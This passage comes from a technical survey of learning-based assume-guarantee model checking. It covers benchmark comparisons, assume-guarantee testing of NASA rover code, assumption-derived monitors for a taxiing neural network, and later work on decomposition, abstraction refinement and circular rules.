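|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 states | 1.23 MB | 1.60 s | 1.04 MB | 0.024 s |
| 3 | 8 states | 3.54 MB | 4.76 s | 4.05 MB | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 10 states | 9.61 MB | 13.68 s | 14.29 MB | 1.46 s |
| 5 | 12 states | 19.03 MB | 35.23 s | 14.24 MB | 27.73 s |
| 6 | 14 states | 47.09 MB | 91.82 s | out of memory | 600 s |

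For up to five users, checking the whole system was faster than learning. With six users, the whole-system check ran out of memory, while learning finished in about a minute and a half with 47 MB. The whole-system memory figure for five users is slightly below the figure for four and may be a misprint.

Refinement was essential to this result. With the full interface alphabet, learning finished only for two users, and the assumption had 40 states. With three users, the assumption had reached 501 states when learning hit the time or memory limit.

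K9 benefited less. Refinement reduced the largest assumption from 11 to 4 states, but memory fell only from 2.65 to 2.37 MB, and running time rose from 1.82 to 2.53 seconds.

### Testing components against assumptions

Better alphabets help with designs, but real programs are often still too large to model-check, even one component at a time. In her 2012 lecture slides, Păsăreanu wrote that the 2004 approach to code gave good results but might not scale, and she suggested replacing model checking with testing.

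Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu showed in *Assume-Guarantee Testing* (2005) how to use an assumption to test two components separately. The tester runs the first component in an environment that follows the assumption and checks its traces against the property. The tester also runs the second component in an unrestricted environment and checks its traces against the assumption. If a trace from each component passes, the two-premise rule guarantees that every way of combining those two traces satisfies the property. An ordinary test of the assembled system covers only one of these combinations.

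The guarantee is vacuous if the two traces are incompatible. For example, if one component calls a function first and the other expects a different call, no combined run exists. The tester can avoid this problem by recording a run of the assembled system and splitting it into one trace per component. Checking these traces separately can then show that a different ordering of the same events would violate the property, even though the recorded run satisfied it.

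Blundell's group tested K9's actual C++ code, which had grown to about 35,000 lines, with stubs in place of the rover's hardware. In a few seconds, a model checker generated hundreds of test plans from the plan language's grammar. The group instrumented the code by hand and used Eagle, a tool that monitors running programs, to check the traces.

One property required that ExecCondChecker add events to a queue only after the Executive had sent it conditions to check. The design-level assumption was that ExecCondChecker always sets a certain flag before adding an event. In some test runs, it did not set the flag. A plan can contain empty conditions, and the code added an event to the queue immediately for these. The models had not included this behavior.

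The tests found a mismatch between design and code, which the group then corrected. The system as a whole still satisfied the property, so model checking the whole system against that property would have missed the mismatch. As with any testing, untested runs could still contain errors.

### Assumptions as monitors for neural networks

When the environment is the outside world, nobody can check the second premise in advance, so the remaining option is the run-time monitoring that Giannakopoulou and colleagues had suggested. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to software that uses a neural network to interpret camera images.

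The example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

Here M1 consists of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and M2 consists of the camera and the network. The group considered it infeasible to check M2 formally, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing surroundings precisely. They computed the weakest assumption of M1 directly, using a variant of the 2002 construction instead of L*.

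The construction needed one change. It now propagates errors backwards through changes in the aircraft's true position as well as through internal steps, because the network can observe the position but cannot prevent it from changing.

The monitor has no access to the true position during operation, so the group built a second assumption that uses only the network's estimates. As in alphabet refinement, using fewer actions makes the assumption stricter, so a monitor based on it may reject safe sequences.

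The assumptions were much smaller than M1. With nine possible estimates, M1 had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 303 possible estimates, M1 had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. Computing the larger assumption took about 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the version that includes true positions to derive requirements for single images. For example, if the aircraft is far to the right and heading further right, the network is allowed to misjudge either the aircraft's position or its heading, as long as the controller still turns left. Their industrial partner was using these rules to help work out requirements for the network.

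The group tested how restrictive the monitor would be by estimating the network's error rates from 11,108 images and analysing the resulting model with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never violated either safety property. But the probability of breaking the assumption approached 1 as runs got longer, for both versions of the network the group tried. An aircraft with such a monitor would therefore need a safe way to respond when the monitor rejects an estimate.

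## When learning beats checking the whole system, and how other researchers responded

For the rover arbiter, learning beat checking the whole system only once the model had six users. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the same comparison on two models that other researchers had used before, and learning did less well.

### Gas Station and Chiron

Gas Station models a self-service petrol station with an operator, two pumps and three to five customers. The operator must give customers the correct change for the pump they used. Chiron models a graphical user interface in which a dispatcher sends two to five components, called artists, notice of events. Its first property is that the dispatcher notifies the artists of an event before receiving the next one. The second is that it notifies them of an event only after receiving it.

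An earlier study had applied learning to four properties of Gas Station and nine of Chiron. The group deliberately chose from the properties on which learning had done badly. Each run was limited to 1 GB of memory and 30 minutes.

The table shows the recursive method with alphabet refinement, which treats every module as a separate component. The order of the modules determines the interface at each level, so the group generated all possible orders offline and used the one with the smallest interfaces in total. Some larger systems had too many orders to generate, so for these the group reused the order from a smaller version.

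| System | Size | Memory, learning | Time, learning | Memory, whole system | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Station | 3 | 2.41 MB | 13.29 s | 1.41 MB | 0.034 s |
| Gas Station | 5 | 5.34 MB | 46.90 s | 6.33 MB | 0.78 s |
| Chiron, property 1 | 2 | 0.93 MB | 2.38 s | 0.88 MB | 0.041 s |
| Chiron, property 1 | 5 | 7.82 MB | 6.56 s | 13.39 MB | 1.202 s |
| Chiron, property 2 | 2 | 1.68 MB | 40.11 s | 1.21 MB | 0.035 s |
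| Chiron, property 2 | 5 | 32.03 MB | over 30 min | 15.70 MB | 1.53 s |

At the largest size, learning used less memory for Gas Station and for Chiron's first property, but it was slower in every case, taking 60 times as long for Gas Station with five customers. For Chiron's second property, learning timed out from size 3 onwards. Without alphabet refinement, none of the 11 recursive runs on these two systems finished.

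Splitting each system into just two groups of modules changed the results. With refinement, learning now proved Chiron's second property at size 5 in 18 seconds, but it needed 164 MB, about ten times as much as the whole-system check. For Gas Station with five customers, it needed 248 MB, about 40 times as much. Learning can need more memory because, as Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou (2008) note in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, one part of a system can have more states than the entire system. When that part is on its own, the other modules no longer restrict what it does.

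### Symmetric and circular rules

The basic rule treats the two components differently, since only M1 gets an assumption. The symmetric rule, which the group had proposed in 2003, gives each component one. For two components it reads:

1. ⟨A1⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A2⟩ M2 ⟨P⟩
3. Every trace that A1 and A2 both forbid satisfies P
4. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨P⟩

To see why this is sound, suppose the system had a trace that violates P. M1 takes part in that trace, and M1 satisfies P whenever A1 holds, so A1 must forbid the trace. A2 must forbid it for the same reason. But then, by the third premise, the trace satisfies P, which is a contradiction.

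The tool runs a separate copy of L* for each component. If the third premise fails, the Teacher replays the counterexample trace on every component. If all of them violate P, the error is real. Otherwise the Teacher weakens the assumption of each component that did not violate P.

The circular rule, which Orna Grumberg and David Long had published in 1991, adds one step to the recursive method. The last component also gets an assumption, An. M1 then appears again and must satisfy An without any assumption.

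The next table compares the three rules at the largest size of each system, all with alphabet refinement.

| System | Basic rule | Symmetric rule | Circular rule | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Station, 5 customers | 46.90 s | over 30 min | 58.74 s | 0.78 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 6.56 s | 249.3 s | 7.14 s | 1.202 s |
| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | over 30 min | 57.94 s | over 30 min | 1.53 s |
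| Rover arbiter, 6 users | 91.82 s | 47.90 s | 79.17 s | out of memory |

The symmetric rule worked on Chiron's second property where the basic rule had failed, and it nearly halved the time for the arbiter, but it was much worse on the other two problems. The circular rule mostly performed like the basic one, except that it was slightly faster on the arbiter and failed on Chiron's second property even with two artists, which the basic rule could handle. Păsăreanu and colleagues concluded that the basic rule was the most effective overall and that the others were worth keeping for cases where it fails.

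Circular rules also faced a theoretical objection, because Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that compositional circular rules cannot be both sound and complete. A rule is complete if suitable assumptions exist whenever the system satisfies the property, and the learning method needs completeness to guarantee that it terminates. Păsăreanu and colleagues replied that Maier's theorem does not cover rules like theirs, in which extra assumptions appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. Being free to choose those assumptions can make a rule complete, as with the basic rule, where M2 itself can serve as the assumption.

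### The Massachusetts study

Jamieson Cobleigh, who helped develop the L* method at Ames, later evaluated it at the University of Massachusetts. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2006) asked whether assume-guarantee reasoning has any advantage over checking the whole system when a computer finds the assumptions.

They tried every way of dividing a system's modules into two groups. The number of divisions grows quickly with the number of modules, reaching 511 for a system with ten. They used two verifiers, LTSA and FLAVERS. FLAVERS applies flow analysis to concurrent programs. They then made the systems larger by adding copies of a repeated task.

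Assume-guarantee reasoning could, in only a few cases, verify a property on a larger system than whole-system checking could, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The Massachusetts group called this result preliminary but discouraging, and wrote that it raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning. Cobleigh reached the same conclusion in his thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning* (2007), as did the group in the journal version of *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008).

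Păsăreanu and colleagues summarised the 2006 study more favourably. They wrote that for most of the 13 properties of Gas Station and Chiron, learning performed better than checking the whole system and produced assumptions with just one state.

Both accounts can be right if the favourable one applies to small systems. The decompositions the NASA group took from the study were the best at size 2, and a saving at that size may matter little at larger sizes. In the NASA group's runs on Chiron, the memory needed to check the whole system grew about fivefold from four artists to five. At that rate, a method that needs a fifth of the memory can handle one more artist before it reaches the same limit, and a method that needs a twenty-fifth can handle two more.

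To handle much larger systems, a method needs memory use that grows more slowly. On the rover arbiter, learning's memory use did grow more slowly than that of checking the whole system when the number of users rose from five to six.

The Massachusetts experiments also tested a different version of the method, using two-way splits without alphabet refinement. The NASA group succeeded with six users by combining alphabet refinement with recursion, so the Massachusetts result counts less against the later method. But the group never tested Gas Station or Chiron at a size where whole-system checking failed, so its evidence for better scaling comes mostly from the arbiter.

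### Choosing how to split a system

Trying every split is useful in an experiment but not in practice, because it takes far more work than checking the whole system once. Wonhong Nam and Rajeev Alur automated the choice of split in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition* (2006), using hypergraph partitioning, which divides a network into groups with few links between them. Zhu, He and colleagues used data mining for the same purpose in *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*.

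Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) judged in *Recomposition* that automatic decomposition had achieved limited success so far. Their tool, Recomp-Verify, checks specifications written in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. It splits a specification into as many components as it can, ideally one per state variable, and then regroups them into larger ones.

Instead of learning assumptions, Recomp-Verify starts with the component that contains the property's variables and adds the others one at a time, after shrinking each by merging equivalent states. It stops as soon as the error state is unreachable, because the remaining components can only restrict the system further and cannot make the error reachable again.

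Dardik and colleagues illustrate this with two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to commit a transaction. With ten databases, the standard TLA+ model checker, TLC, had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. Recomp-Verify split the protocol into four components and proved the property in 92 seconds. When the researchers regrouped these components into three by hand, the time fell to 51 seconds.

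Because the best grouping is hard to predict, Recomp-Verify runs four strategies in parallel, including checking the whole system with TLC, and takes the first answer. With four threads each and a ten-minute limit, Recomp-Verify finished 32 of 33 benchmarks and TLC finished 24. But TLC was faster on 14 benchmarks and Recomp-Verify on 11. The whole-system strategy was also the fastest of the four on 18 of the 32 benchmarks that Recomp-Verify finished. Decomposition helped mainly on large systems and on those that split into at least four components.

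Dardik and Kang then turned to a kind of proof that does not enumerate states. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) is about inductive invariants, which are formulas that hold at the start and that every step preserves. Invariants describe states, but components are easier to combine by their actions, so the theory has one layer for states and another for actions.

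### Large state sets and large alphabets

LTSA explores states one by one. In 2005 Alur, P. Madhusudan and Nam built a version of the learning method on NuSMV, a symbolic model checker. NuSMV represents whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that can encode a very large set compactly. Nam and Alur extended this version in their work on decomposition.

Large alphabets are a separate difficulty because each additional action requires L* to make more membership queries. The problem is worst for components that communicate through shared memory, where each combination of values may count as a separate action. Nishant Sinha and Edmund Clarke addressed this in 2007 by clustering the alphabet and using a solver for Boolean formulas as the model checker.

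Sagar Chaki and Ofer Strichman developed a form of alphabet refinement in the same year as the NASA group. Their version starts with no actions. After each false violation, it computes the smallest alphabet that rules out every false violation found so far. Păsăreanu and colleagues pointed out that finding this smallest alphabet is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. Their own heuristics need much less computation but may add actions that the proof does not need.

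### Abstraction refinement in place of learning

L* can only produce deterministic automata, and these can be exponentially larger than non-deterministic ones for the same behaviour. Bobaru and colleagues avoided this by deriving the assumption from M2 instead of learning it from M1. Their method, AGAR, works as follows:

1. Merge all states of M2 into a single state that allows every interface action. This is the first assumption, A.
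2. Check ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If the check succeeds, the property holds.
3. If it fails, replay the counterexample on M2. If M2 can perform it, the error is real.
4. Otherwise, split a merged state so that A no longer allows the counterexample, and return to step 2.

The second premise of the basic rule never needs checking, because a simplified copy of M2 always allows everything M2 does. Each split brings the copy closer to M2, so the process ends after at most as many splits as M2 has states.

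In the Input/Output channel, the first assumption allows *output* immediately, which violates Order. The real Output component has to receive a *send* first, so AGAR separates the state in which Output can produce an output from its other two states. The new two-state assumption is enough for the proof. It matches the assumption A2 that L* found in Cobleigh and colleagues' example, except that it does not allow a second *send* in a row. Bobaru and colleagues report that L* needed two more states and two more iterations than AGAR here. In the earlier example, L* also stopped at two states, so the difference may come from which counterexamples the model checker returned.

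The group compared AGAR with learning on Gas Station, Chiron and the two rover models. With the two-way splits from the earlier experiments, AGAR matched or beat learning in more than half the cases. It did best when M2 was small. For Gas Station with five customers, where M2 had 3,447 states, AGAR took 83 seconds and learning took 189, both with alphabet refinement. AGAR did worse on Chiron with five artists, where M2 had 129,228 states.

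The group then chose splits that gave the two sides similar numbers of states. By its count, AGAR was faster in 14 of 21 cases and used less memory in 16. Most of its speed advantage came from runs without alphabet refinement. With refinement, each method was faster in six of the 12 cases.

Bobaru and colleagues thought the ultimate test of a compositional technique was whether it scaled better than checking the whole system. They expected AGAR to pass this test once they extended it to more than two components, but these experiments compared AGAR only with learning.

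### Circular reasoning and liveness

Later researchers returned to circular rules. Abd Elkader (2016), at the Technion in Israel, automated such a rule in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* and obtained smaller assumptions than those learned with a non-circular rule.

Ocan Sankur has extended circular reasoning to liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. Only an infinite run can violate such a property, so the finite counterexamples that the Ames method relies on are not enough. Sankur's tool, the *Automatic Circular Assume Guarantee Model Checker*, accompanies a 2024 paper. Its assumptions are deterministic automata for safety properties and, for liveness properties, formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes how a run unfolds over time.

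The tool replaces L* with passive learning, in which the learner receives a set of examples and looks for an automaton or formula that fits them, without asking membership queries. The method works directly on systems with more than two components, and users can substitute a different learning algorithm or model checker. Sankur presents the experiments as evidence that the approach is feasible.
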